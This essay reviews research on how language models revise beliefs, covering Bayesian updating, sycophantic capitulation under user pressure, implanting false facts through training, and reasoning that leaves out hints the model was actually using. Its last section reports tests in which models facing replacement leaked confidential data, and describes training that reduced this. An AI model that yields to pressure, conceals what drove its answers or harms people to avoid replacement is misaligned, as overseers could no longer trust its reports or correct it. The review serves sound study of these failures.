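When language models receive new evidence, they make many of the same mistakes as people, and some that people rarely make. The mistakes that matter depend partly on how the model's answer changed, because retraining a model is very different from arguing with it.

### Four ways to change a model's answers

Suppose a chatbot tells people to bake cakes at 350°F, and someone wants it to say 450°F instead. A user could type the new temperature into the context window, perhaps with reasons. The user could also have the model reason before it answers, which adds no evidence but may help it work out what the evidence implies. A developer could change the model's weights, either by editing the stored fact directly or by training the model further on documents that treat 450°F as normal.

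In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared typing claims into the prompt, editing the model and training it further as ways to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B. For typing, they had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts and used whichever worked best. For editing, they used a method called AlphaEdit to make the model connect, for example, "the optimal temperature for cake baking" with 450°F. For further training, they generated 40,000 documents that fitted the claim, such as news articles and textbook passages, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

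They then set tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Models that had received the claim in a prompt or through training usually relied on it, unless it was blatantly false. Edited models often failed to use the claim, and might pick up one part of it without connecting it to the rest.

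| Route | What changes | How long the change lasts | Whether related answers follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text in the context window | Activations | Until the text leaves the window | Usually, but the change may not survive a challenge |
| Reasoning before answering | The text in the window, and so the later activations | As long as the reasoning stays in the window | More often than without reasoning |
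| Editing a stored fact | Selected weights | Until someone changes the weights again | Rarely |
| Further training | Many weights | Until someone changes the weights again | Often, if the claim is plausible |

### Are larger models closer to Bayes' theorem?

Most experiments on updating put the evidence in the context window. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, studied base models in this way. In one example, they measured how likely a model was to continue "My favourite author is" with "Jane Austen" rather than "William Shakespeare", with and without the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" before it. The observed update is the change in the log odds:

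Δ_observed = log[P(c₁|x) / P(c₂|x)] − log[P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

Here c₁ and c₂ are the two authors and x is the sentence about social observers. The researchers also measured how likely the model was to produce that sentence after each author's name. By Bayes' rule, the update should equal

Δ_expected = log[P(x|c₁) / P(x|c₂)]

They made 6,460 comparisons of this kind and calculated the correlation between the two quantities. The correlation was 0.66 for a Llama 3 model with 1.2 billion weights and 0.74 for one with 8 billion. Across five families, the correlation rose with the logarithm of the number of weights (r = 0.91).

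A high correlation means that stronger evidence tends to produce larger updates, but the updates can still be the wrong size. On average, every model updated too little. The largest Qwen 2.5 model's updates were about 0.48 times the expected size on the logarithmic scale. Evidence that was four times as likely for an Austen reader, by the model's own probabilities, would typically double the odds rather than quadruple them. Imran and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the sentences used as evidence were much less probable than the names. They also warn against applying their results to chatbots, since they tested only base models with fewer than 15 billion weights.

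Later studies of models' stated probabilities found more inconsistency. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that the probabilities models gave in separate conversations often failed to add up to 1, or changed when the researchers described the same thing differently. Stronger models mostly avoided such errors within one conversation, but their updates still differed greatly from an ideal Bayesian's updates on the same evidence. Reasoning helped substantially in at least one of the two tasks tested. The remaining mistakes were mostly numerical errors, and the models usually applied Bayes' rule correctly.

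*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models still deviated from Bayes' rule when told to follow it, although large models could imitate several biased ways of updating on request. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that can imitate a bias on request may also be imitating one without being asked.

A model's writing may not reflect its internal states. In the early rounds of the games studied in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' internal updates were much closer to Bayes' rule than the updates they stated. Updating got worse as the games went on.

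*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a test of whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another. If you are a Bayesian, your present forecast should equal the average of the forecasts you expect to make after the next observation. Suppose you think a bent coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. If heads would raise your forecast to about 67% and tails would lower it to 50%, the average is

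0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.6

If the average were 65%, you would have a reason to raise your forecast before tossing the coin. The paper cites earlier experiments in which modern language models broke this rule.

### Updating on patients and experiments

In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. In the main experiments, Qwen3-8B estimated each patient's risk of needing one within 24 hours. The researchers then kept the model's previous estimate the same and changed the latest respiratory measurements, so that the patient seemed better or worse by varying amounts.

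| Strength of the new evidence | Average change if the patient seemed worse | Average change if the patient seemed better |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 percentage points | −11.7 |
| Moderate | +30.9 | −18.7 |
| Strong | +45.2 | −25.6 |

The model's estimates followed both the direction and the strength of the evidence. Neutral information left them unchanged, and repeating old information hardly affected them. They moved more in response to bad news than to good, partly because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall. After the researchers adjusted for this, bad news still had a larger effect when the evidence was moderate or strong, but good news had a slightly larger effect when the evidence was subtle.

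This unevenness may be rational. A sharp deterioration may be a better guide to the next day than an equally sharp improvement, and Bayes' rule requires equal updates only when the evidence is equally informative. The model may also have given high estimates because overlooking a dying patient is worse than raising a false alarm. In that case, its estimates would reflect both a belief about the patient and something like the builder's cautious assumption about timber prices.

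The influence of earlier estimates is more worrying. When the researchers kept the current measurements the same but raised the earlier estimate in the prompt from 10% to 90%, the new estimate rose by 26 percentage points on average. An earlier estimate can be useful if it reflects information that is no longer available, but when Qwen3-8B received its own earlier estimates, its error grew in 46% of cases and shrank in only 30%. All eight models made larger errors on average with their earlier estimates than without them. Some of what looks like bad updating may be a lack of medical knowledge, since Qwen3-8B's average squared error was 0.28, and always guessing 50% would have scored 0.25.

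Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested more capable models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A typical hypothesis was that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in one line of cancer cells. The models read up to 16 related results, one at a time, and gave a probability after each. The researchers measured each update in decibans:

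w = 10 log₁₀(new odds / old odds)

An update of 10 decibans multiplies the odds by ten. The researchers compared the models' updates with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported. On average, the updates went in the right direction but were too large. In Qwen3 without reasoning, they were about eight times larger than the outcomes justified. Claude's and GPT's updates were also too large, but by less.

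This is compatible with Imran and colleagues' finding that their models updated too little. Imran and colleagues compared each update with the model's own estimate of how likely the evidence was, whereas Igoe and colleagues compared it with the facts. A model could therefore greatly overestimate the importance of a result and still update less than its own estimate required.

Igoe and colleagues also changed the order of the evidence, which should not affect the final probability. One version of Qwen3 that they had trained to classify hypotheses gave extra weight to earlier results. The effect was about 1 deciban, enough to change the odds by roughly a quarter. Reasoning reduced this kind of bias by about half a deciban.

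Another test combined a result supporting a hypothesis with a matching result against it. The update for the pair should have equalled the sum of the two separate updates, but in Qwen3 without reasoning it was off by 7.5 decibans, more than a fivefold difference in the odds. A small discrepancy might be reasonable if the results were not independent, but one this large is hard to justify. Training that rewarded accurate probabilities reduced the discrepancy to less than 1 deciban and largely corrected the overreaction, so these errors don't seem to be a fixed limit on what such a network can do.

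### Recognising that evidence defeats a conclusion

People often use defeasible reasoning, which means drawing conclusions that they should withdraw if they learn of an exception. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested it in language models with made-up words, so that the models could not rely on remembered facts. For example, a model might read that kitylus are normally atool and that Deraw is a kitylu. It should conclude that Deraw is atool, then withdraw that conclusion if it reads that Deraw is an exception. After each new fact, the model answered whether the conclusion held and whether the fact had strengthened it, weakened it or made no difference.

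When a new fact defeated a conclusion that GPT-5-mini had accepted, the model correctly labelled the fact as weakening the conclusion 95% of the time, but it gave up the conclusion only 20% of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85% and 15%. Most models also handled supporting facts more accurately than defeating ones, as people with confirmation bias do.

In ordinary conversation, you can admit that something weakens a conclusion and still accept the conclusion. If the chance of rain falls from 90% to 70%, you may still expect rain. But in these problems, the new fact defeated the conclusion completely, so the correct answer was "no". The models may have interpreted the question more loosely than the researchers intended. We don't know whether people would do the same, because the researchers didn't test people on these problems.

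The correct labels may not show that the models understood the evidence. In the original test, models said whether the conclusion held before they labelled the new fact. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order of the questions, Gemma 4 31B's rate of correct labels for defeating facts fell from 97% to 26%. The original results therefore don't establish that the model recognised that the conclusion had failed and kept it anyway.

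Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points less accurate on defeating facts than on supporting ones when it answered immediately, but reasoning first reduced the gap to less than one point. Reasoning does not reliably remove this bias, since GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering and had a gap of 67 points. But GPT-5-mini had almost no gap on problems about properties that members of a category inherit, so it could change its answers when the problem took a different form.

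### Changing one's mind or giving way

A model may also change its answer because the user wants it to. This is an example of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them instead of following the evidence. Sycophancy is easy to confuse with revision because a user's opinion can be evidence. If a plumber tells a chatbot that its advice about a boiler is wrong, the chatbot has a good reason to reconsider.

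In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate sycophancy from a reasonable response to the user's opinion. They asked models to estimate probabilities for questions such as whether an action was moral or how a negotiation would end. One version of each question gave only the evidence. Another added that someone with a common first name, such as Emma, believed a particular answer. The last version replaced "Emma believes" with "I believe". If the user's opinion is no better informed than Emma's, it should have the same effect, so any further shift towards the user is a sign of sycophancy.

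Changing "Emma" to "I" multiplied the odds by about 1.9 in the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, but by only 1.07 in Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o-mini gave considerable weight to another person's opinion but hardly any more to the user's. Users sometimes know more than Emma, for example about their own negotiations, but that would not explain why models differed so much on the same questions.

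Atwell and colleagues also compared each answer with what Bayes' rule implied from the model's own stated probabilities. Sycophancy usually increased the error when a model had already updated too far, but reduced it when the model had updated too little, because the user happened to push it in the right direction. A model can therefore end up closer to the rational answer without having responded to the evidence, so we can't identify belief revision from the final probability alone.

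Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, used pressure without contrary evidence to try to talk models out of the claims that the Earth is round, people landed on the Moon, evolution is real, Madrid is the capital of Spain and 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Each conversation lasted 20 turns, with a different tactic at each turn. The tactics included appealing to friendship, questioning whether a language model could know anything and using the model's earlier concessions against it.

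Every model gave way on at least one path. The earlier models usually gave way within three to eight turns. DeepSeek Reasoner, for example, agreed that the Earth was flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable and take a risk. Some later models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted appeals to friendship but gave way to sceptical arguments. They first conceded that their confidence came only from patterns in their training data, then concluded that they could no longer stand by the claim.

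The study counted a model as giving way if, in any of five runs, it endorsed the false claim or suspended judgement. Suspending judgement is much less damaging than endorsing a falsehood. For example, a philosophy student may admit that she can't prove she isn't deceived about arithmetic and still check her change in a shop. The study did not test people with the same conversation, so we don't know how many would have kept their original view.

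One sign that a belief has really changed is that related beliefs change too. After agreeing that the Earth was flat, GPT-4o explained horizons and sunsets in ways that fit a flat Earth, but a novelist could do the same without believing it. A more informative test would be whether the model then planned a flight from Chile to Australia as if the Earth were flat, in a task that gave it no reason to continue the story.

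### Editing and implanting beliefs

Developers who want a correction to last beyond one conversation usually have to alter the model's weights. According to the summary in *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026), Hase and colleagues argued in 2024 that the methods for doing this lacked the consistency and locality that belief revision needs. Roughly, an edit should change whatever depends on the old belief and nothing else.

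These requirements are difficult to meet because it is often unclear what depends on a belief. Slocum and colleagues implanted the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law rather than an inverse square law. A model that accepts this claim could change its belief about the length of a year, or it could suppose that something else keeps the year the same. As with the black swan, either revision would be consistent. Slocum and colleagues dealt with this by writing several paragraphs about a world in which the claim was true and basing the training documents on that description.

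The researchers then tested how deeply the model believed the implanted claims. They told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find errors in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt often abandoned it, whereas models trained on the documents usually defended it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

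Training was less effective at implanting claims that contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text. Probes also distinguished such claims from genuine knowledge, whereas more plausible ones often had internal representations similar to those of true statements.

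Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for a way to make claims in a prompt work more like claims learned in training. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, each with its fact in a marked part of the prompt, then put new false facts in the same place. On simple questions, the original model used the new fact without mentioning the prompt in 9% of its answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The measure is strict because it excludes answers that mention the prompt, and someone who says "my doctor told me" may still believe what the doctor said.

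The researchers also examined the model's activations with the method Gurnee and colleagues used to find a workspace in Claude. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact than when it did not. After training, they appeared about as strongly for a false fact as for a true one. However, the new model was less able to withstand repeated challenges than models trained on a single fact.

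The original model's attitude to a false claim in its prompt looks more like acceptance than belief. It goes along with the claim in the conversation while still representing it internally as false. These experiments mostly used claims that conflicted with what the models had already learned, so they don't show that models never believe claims in a prompt. Models might treat a true and well-supported correction quite differently.

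Further training can produce something closer to belief, but it is doubtful whether the model has revised its beliefs. Someone who read 40,000 articles recommending baking cakes at 450°F might reasonably change her mind, but she could also ask who wrote them and why her own cakes kept burning. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the documents whether or not they contain good reasons. It can also affect unrelated beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on one false fact got worse at telling real things from fictional ones such as Hogwarts.

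### Which failures count against belief

If a model responds badly to evidence but we can still tell what it takes to be true, the failure counts only against its rationality. Such a failure counts against the model having beliefs when its answers conflict so much that we can't attribute any stable view to it.

| Failure | Human comparison | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Updating too little or too much | People updated too little in Edwards's experiment with chips and overreacted to a short description in Kahneman and Tversky's | Rationality |
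| Giving too much weight to early evidence or an earlier estimate | Ross's subjects kept believing in their ability after learning that their scores were made up | Rationality |
| Resisting evidence against a conclusion | People do this too, in what psychologists call confirmation bias | Rationality, if the conclusion continues to guide other answers |
| Calling a fact damaging to a conclusion but still asserting the conclusion | Some people can't fault an argument and still reject where it leads | Rationality, and belief too if the answers depend on the order of the questions |
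| Giving incompatible probabilities in separate conversations | A person may give different odds on different days, but can usually notice and correct the conflict | Belief on the part of the network, more than belief within one conversation |
| Abandoning a claim from the prompt under challenge | People drop assumptions they made for the sake of argument | Belief in that claim, but not belief in general |

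Few studies compare models directly with people, and their results differ. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared the final probabilities given by people, GPT-4o and Claude with those that Bayes' rule implied from their own earlier answers. All three departed from the rule by a statistically significant amount but were still reasonably accurate. However, Atwell and colleagues cite work by Qiu and colleagues that found models' updates were further from Bayes' rule than people's.

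Giving way to social pressure is harder to classify. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often agreed with a group's plainly wrong judgement about the lengths of lines, and some later admitted that they had not believed it. They still had beliefs, even though their answers were poor evidence of them. A chatbot that agrees the Earth is flat might likewise have a belief that its answer doesn't reflect, or it might have no settled view.

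Sokol and colleagues suggest checking whether a model's internal representation of a claim changes when the model gives in to a user. If the model agreed with a user who denied that the Earth is round, but still represented it as round and used that information in other tasks, its agreement would be evidence against its honesty, not against its having beliefs. If the representation itself changed back and forth under slight pressure, there would be much less reason to call it a belief.

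## The difference between acting on an idea and being changed by it

If a chatbot agrees that the Earth is flat after a long appeal to friendship, the user's words have changed its answer, but we would hesitate to say that it acted on an idea. The difference is clearer in animals and people:

- A dog stops begging at the table because its owner gives it a biscuit whenever it lies down instead.
- A man reads in a letter that his brother has died, and faints.
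- A woman hears an argument that chickens on factory farms suffer, and stops buying chicken.

A woman who doesn't buy chicken because the birds suffer is acting on an idea. Their suffering is her reason, and she would lose that reason if someone convinced her that they don't suffer. A man who faints when he reads a letter has also taken in an idea, because he would not have fainted if the letter had announced his brother's wedding. But he didn't faint for a reason, so the idea changed him without his acting on it. A dog that responds to biscuits isn't acting on an idea either, and nobody has told it anything.

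### Kant's laws and Dennett's ladder

Immanuel Kant drew a similar distinction in 1785, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*. He wrote that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its representation of laws. A stone falls according to the law of gravity but has no idea of it. Someone who keeps a promise because she thinks people should keep their promises is acting on a rule she has in mind.

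The chess program that tended to get its queen out early was more like the stone, because it conformed to a rule it did not contain. McCarthy's advice taker held its rules as sentences and derived its actions from them, so it comes close to Kant's description. Kant added that deriving actions from laws takes reason, but he did not settle whether a mechanical derivation would count.

Daniel Dennett replaced Kant's single line with a ladder of four kinds of creature. Darwinian creatures, on the bottom rung, have fixed behaviour and die out if it is bad. Skinnerian creatures, such as dogs, try different actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards. Popperian creatures test actions on an inner model of the world, so they can reject a bad plan before it harms them. Gregorian creatures also think with tools from their culture, especially words.

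Language models don't fit neatly on one rung. In post-training, people's rankings shape a chatbot's behaviour much as biscuits shape the dog's. But a chatbot that writes out three plans and rejects two before answering seems to be doing what a Popperian creature does. It is really doing so only if the written plans affect its choice.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

On a demanding account, the woman acted on the argument because she saw the birds' suffering as a reason to stop buying chicken. The philosopher Paul Boghossian built this idea into his account of inference as the taking condition, which requires a thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that. For example, someone remembers that it rained in the night and concludes that the streets are wet. If the memory had merely triggered that belief, as a smell can trigger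 a memory, they would not have inferred anything.

It is hard to say what taking involves. If it is a further belief, that rain in the night supports the conclusion that the streets are wet, then she would apparently have to take this belief and her memory together to support the conclusion. That would require another belief, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll described this regress in an 1895 story about a tortoise that accepts every premise Achilles offers but always wants one more before it will accept the conclusion.

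*The Hereby-Commit Account of Inference* tries to stop the regress by denying that a thinker must take the premises to support a conclusion before drawing it. On this view, drawing the conclusion is itself representing the premises as supporting it. If that is right, people have no separate state of taking, so researchers can't look for one in a machine.

Others give up the condition. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* argues that people can infer a conclusion without representing that the premises support it. Wright (2012) also recommends dropping the condition, partly by comparing inference with rational action. The comparison is helpful. Someone who picks up an umbrella because it is raining acts for a reason, and she need not first judge that rain is a reason to pick up umbrellas.

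Millière and Buckner report a further objection, that the condition excludes unconscious reasoning and the reasoning of animals. It might exclude some of Boghossian's own examples. He notes that an adult may conclude immediately that the streets are wet, with no apparent state of taking, and he discusses a child who draws a conclusion during a game of hide-and-seek. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) describes Cameron Buckner's example of lions that have learned when they can safely attack a giraffe. A giraffe's kick is dangerous, but not if the giraffe is stuck in a sandy riverbed.

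*Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* (Melis and Monsó, 2023) distinguishes responding to evidence from reflecting on it. A gazelle that sees no predators at a waterhole may believe that it is safe to drink, then give up that belief when it hears a rustle in the bushes. To do this, it needs only to be sensitive to the evidence. Melis and Monsó think a better sign of reflection is a response to an undermining defeater, information that weakens the evidence for a belief without supporting an alternative.

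Chimpanzees seem to respond to information that undermines their evidence. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, gave them conflicting clues about where a reward was. According to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*, the researchers sometimes undermined the stronger clue, for instance by revealing that the food in a box was only a picture, or that a rattle came from a stone. The chimpanzees were then more likely to change their choice than in trials where the clue was not undermined. This shows that researchers can test for sensitivity to reasons without asking for an explanation, though it doesn't prove that the chimpanzees thought about the quality of their evidence.

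### A more modest account

We can describe acting on an idea without settling what taking is. On a modest account, a change in behaviour counts as acting on an idea only if it depends on the idea's content, extends to new cases the idea covers, and goes away if someone refutes the idea.

The woman meets all three conditions. She would not have stopped buying chicken if the argument had been about the price of petrol, and she also reconsiders the chicken sandwiches she buys at work. She would start buying chicken again if she learned that the birds were well treated and had no other objection. The man who fainted meets only the condition about content. If he learned that the letter was meant for a neighbour, he would be relieved, but he would still have fainted.

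Gottlieb and colleagues quote a similar case from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum. Someone eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and vomits. Even if he learns that the fish was poisoned and that lutefisk in general is not to blame, the smell will keep making him feel sick, because this information does not remove the association he has formed.

The third condition can't be absolute, since people sometimes keep a belief after losing their evidence for it, as Ross's subjects did after learning that their scores on the suicide notes were false. A more sensible test would measure how far refuting an idea reverses the change in behaviour it caused, and would compare machines with people on the same materials.

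### Davidson's climber

In 1973 Donald Davidson described a case that is a problem for any account of this kind. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire gave him a reason to let go and caused him to let go, but he didn't let go for that reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out in general how beliefs and desires must cause an action for it to be done for a reason.

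A chatbot could behave like the climber. Suppose a graphic description of a chicken farm leads it to treat the whole conversation as distressing, so it stops suggesting recipes and offers the user a helpline. The description has caused the chatbot to stop suggesting chicken, but not by giving it a reason to.

The other two conditions rule out both cases. The climber's trembling would not make him unclip a second rope, even if that would also get rid of the weight. The chatbot drops lentils along with the chicken. We could imagine a climber whose nerves always happened to produce the behaviour that his reasons supported, even in new situations and after corrections. But the more reliably they did so, the harder it would be to say what was missing.

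### The argument that ChatGPT does not think

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, use the connection between thinking and reasons against language models. Their argument has two premises:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. Therefore, ChatGPT does not think.

The argument is valid, because nothing can be both rational and not rational. Gottlieb and colleagues explain that Stoljar and Zhang count a thinker as rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference as correct if its starting beliefs entail or confirm its conclusion.

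Stoljar and Zhang don't claim that premise 1 is a necessary truth, and they allow for the ordinary errors that psychologists find in people. But if none of a creature's beliefs ever supported another, they think it would be better to conclude that the creature doesn't think at all than that it thinks very badly.

Gottlieb and colleagues reply that an incorrect inference is still an inference, and that making inferences is a way of thinking. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference as wrong still accepts that the pupil made one. This reply is good when we can tell what the pupil inferred, but it is less convincing in Stoljar and Zhang's extreme case, because if nothing a system did ever made sense in light of its beliefs, we would have little basis for saying which beliefs it had. An interpretationist would probably side with Stoljar and Zhang here.

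Premise 2 is weaker. It relies on the claim that a model's starting beliefs could only be about words, such as the belief that "wet" often follows "the streets are". That belief is no evidence that any street is wet. But if training can give a model's states the function of tracking the world, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, its starting beliefs can be about streets too. Its inferences would then not all be bad. For instance, when researchers made an intensive-care patient's measurements worse, Qwen3-8B raised its estimate of the risk.

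### Whether models only associate

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the argument, but they believe that language models probably think only by association, if they think at all. Gottlieb and colleagues classify a step from one thought to another by what can change it. If only conditioning, and not reasons, can change the step, it is probably associative, like the step from lutefisk to nausea.

They compare further pretraining to extinction, in which a dog that salivates at a bell gradually stops when no food follows. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will continue "sleep" with "furiously", but the habit will fade if developers then train it on Wikipedia. They compare post-training to counterconditioning, which attaches a good or bad value to an existing association. If raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question", the model stops producing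 it.

Conversation is the hardest case for their view. Given 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7, a model can work out that 4 → 9, and they grant that this doesn't look much like associative learning. But they argue that someone can act on a reason only if they believe it, and that a model's beliefs would be lasting states in its weights, which conversation doesn't change. On their view, then, nothing a user types could be the model's reason for doing anything.

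This standard for belief is too strict. A man who can't form lasting memories can still hear that a bridge is closed and take another road because of it, even if he forgets by evening. The argument may show that the trained network as a whole doesn't act on what a user types, but the model may still do so within one conversation.

### Stated reasons and operative reasons

If we ask a chatbot why it left out the chicken, the reason it gives may not be the one that affected its behaviour.

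Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps by putting hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so about 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and developers may be able to improve on this. Hase and Potts (2026) have trained models to mention such cues. More positively, Mayne and colleagues (2026) argue that models' explanations of themselves help to predict what they do.

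People leave out influences too. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the one furthest to the right. None of them mentioned its position as a reason. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient whose surgeons had disconnected the two hemispheres of his brain. They showed a picture of a chicken claw to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere, which controlled his left hand. That hand pointed to a picture of a shovel. When they asked him why, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

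Psychologists call this confabulation, giving a false explanation without meaning to deceive. An unfaithful explanation is poor evidence of what happened in that case, but it doesn't show that a model never acts for reasons, just as confabulation doesn't show that people never do.

A model's working might also be complete but irrelevant to its answer. Millière and Buckner point out that when a person writes out a proof, each step depends on the one before, but this may not be true of a model. They cite research in which models did better after training on invalid or nonsensical working. In one such study, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained networks to find routes through mazes, and gave some of them working that belonged to a different maze. Those networks performed about as well as the ones trained on correct working, and sometimes better. Perhaps the extra text helped by giving them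 more steps of computation, regardless of its content. These networks learned only a narrow task, so the working of a large chatbot may matter more, but we can't assume that it does just because it makes sense.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied whether explanations keep up when a model's behaviour changes. They used three tasks:

- multiple-choice questions that included a hint
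- moral judgements of people's stories, which an instruction presented as the user's own or as someone else's
- requests that the model might refuse, depending on the role the user claimed to have, such as fiction writer

For each task, the researchers recorded how Qwen3-8B's behaviour changed when they removed the cue, such as the hint. They then trained the model both to predict this change and to keep its ordinary behaviour much as it was. Its behaviour shifted a little anyway, so some of the explanations it had learned were out of date. On new examples where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on the three tasks.

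This is surprising, because every explanation in the training data described the old behaviour. The reason may be that the model seems to use some of the same processing for its answers and its explanations. When the researchers copied activations from one question to another, the changes that most affected the model's answer also tended to affect its explanation (r = 0.89). Another copy of Qwen3-8B, trained to explain the changed model, was worse at it than the changed model itself.

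The result depended on keeping the model's behaviour steady during training; when the behaviour changed, explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new. Guo and colleagues also found that the original model, given only a few examples, explained itself correctly just 14–18% of the time, so the ability came from training. They always asked about a particular cue. A model that can report whether a hint affected its answer may not be able to identify, from everything in a long conversation, what led it to leave out the chicken.

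### Three tests for an experiment

Since a model's explanation can't settle the matter, an experiment should look at what the model does. The three conditions of the modest account can each become a test, here for a model that plans menus after reading the argument about chicken:

1. **Content.** Give other copies of the model a text of the same length and tone that reaches the opposite conclusion, and a version of the original argument with an obvious flaw. The menus should change only when the text supports the change. If they change just as much after the flawed version, the model is probably responding to the tone or to what it thinks the user wants.
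2. **New cases.** Before the experiment, choose cases that the idea covers but the text doesn't mention, such as stock cubes made from factory-farmed chicken. Also choose cases that merely look similar, such as a vegetarian pie with "chicken" in its name. The model should treat the stock cubes differently after reading the argument, but not the pie. If it rejects both, it may have learned only to avoid a word.
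3. **Refutation.** Tell the model that the evidence about the farms was fabricated, without adding any argument for eating chicken or asking it to change the menus. Chicken should return, and so should the stock cubes. For comparison, give another copy an equally long correction of an irrelevant detail, such as the name of a farm, which should make no difference.

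## Experiments that change a model's conduct by giving it ideas

Several experiments from 2026 resemble the one with the menus, except that the researchers mostly trained ideas into a model's weights instead of typing them into its context window. This avoids Gottlieb and colleagues' objection that conversation gives a model no lasting belief to act on. But this training also exposes the model to a lot of text, which may change its conduct in ways unrelated to the idea.

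### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

In the cleanest of these designs, two copies of a model learn the same preferences but read different reasons for them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used preferences about cheese. A model spec is a document that sets out how a developer wants a model to behave, and midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training. The experiment had four steps:

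1. The researchers wrote two specs that favoured the same cheeses, for example cream cheese over Brie. One justified this by the value of affordable things, the other by the value of American things.
2. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on made-up documents discussing the first spec, and another copy on documents discussing the second.
3. They trained both copies on the same chat transcripts, in which an assistant expressed the cheese preferences.
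4. They asked both copies about other subjects.

The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the copy trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both copies learned to prefer cream cheese from the same transcripts, so the transcripts alone can't explain the difference. Other copies were trained on the documents and then given general training in following instructions instead of the cheese transcripts. They showed the new preferences less strongly, so the cheese training contributed too.

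Association could produce the same pattern even if no copy took the value to be the reason for the preference. In 1939 W. J. Brogden reported an experiment in which he repeatedly presented dogs with a bell and a light at the same time. He then used shocks to train them to lift a paw in response to one of the two, and they often lifted it in response to the other as well. The documents may have linked cream cheese with low prices in much the same way, so that training on the cheese also affected how the model responded to low prices.

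It therefore matters whether the documents have to say that the value explains the preference. To test this, a copy could be trained on documents that describe an assistant that likes cream cheese and cares about affordability, but never connect the two. If the copy did not become thriftier after the cheese transcripts, the stated explanation would clearly be important. If it did, the result would be harder to interpret, because a person might also guess that a thrifty friend liked cream cheese for its price. Documents that deny the connection would be a poor substitute for documents that omit it, because models learn imperfectly from documents containing negations, according to evidence cited in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026).

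### Rules, more rules and reasons

Li and colleagues also tried the method on harmful conduct. In these tests, a model manages a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgement, and why a model with little information about its situation shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. The researchers trained models on documents about this spec and then on short conversations showing the desired behaviour. None of the conversations involved using tools or discovering a threat.

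The average rate of harmful conduct fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on the conversations without the documents, but with written-out reasoning, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. With many more conversations, this simpler method worked as well on Qwen3-32B, so the documents may mainly have let the model learn from fewer examples.

These figures don't show whether the reasons in the spec helped, since documents about the rules alone might have worked just as well. The researchers therefore compared three specs with the same five rules. One gave the rules alone, another added reasons for them, and a third added more detailed rules until it was as long as the one with reasons. Both additions reduced harmful conduct, so some of the benefit probably came from saying more about what the rules required.

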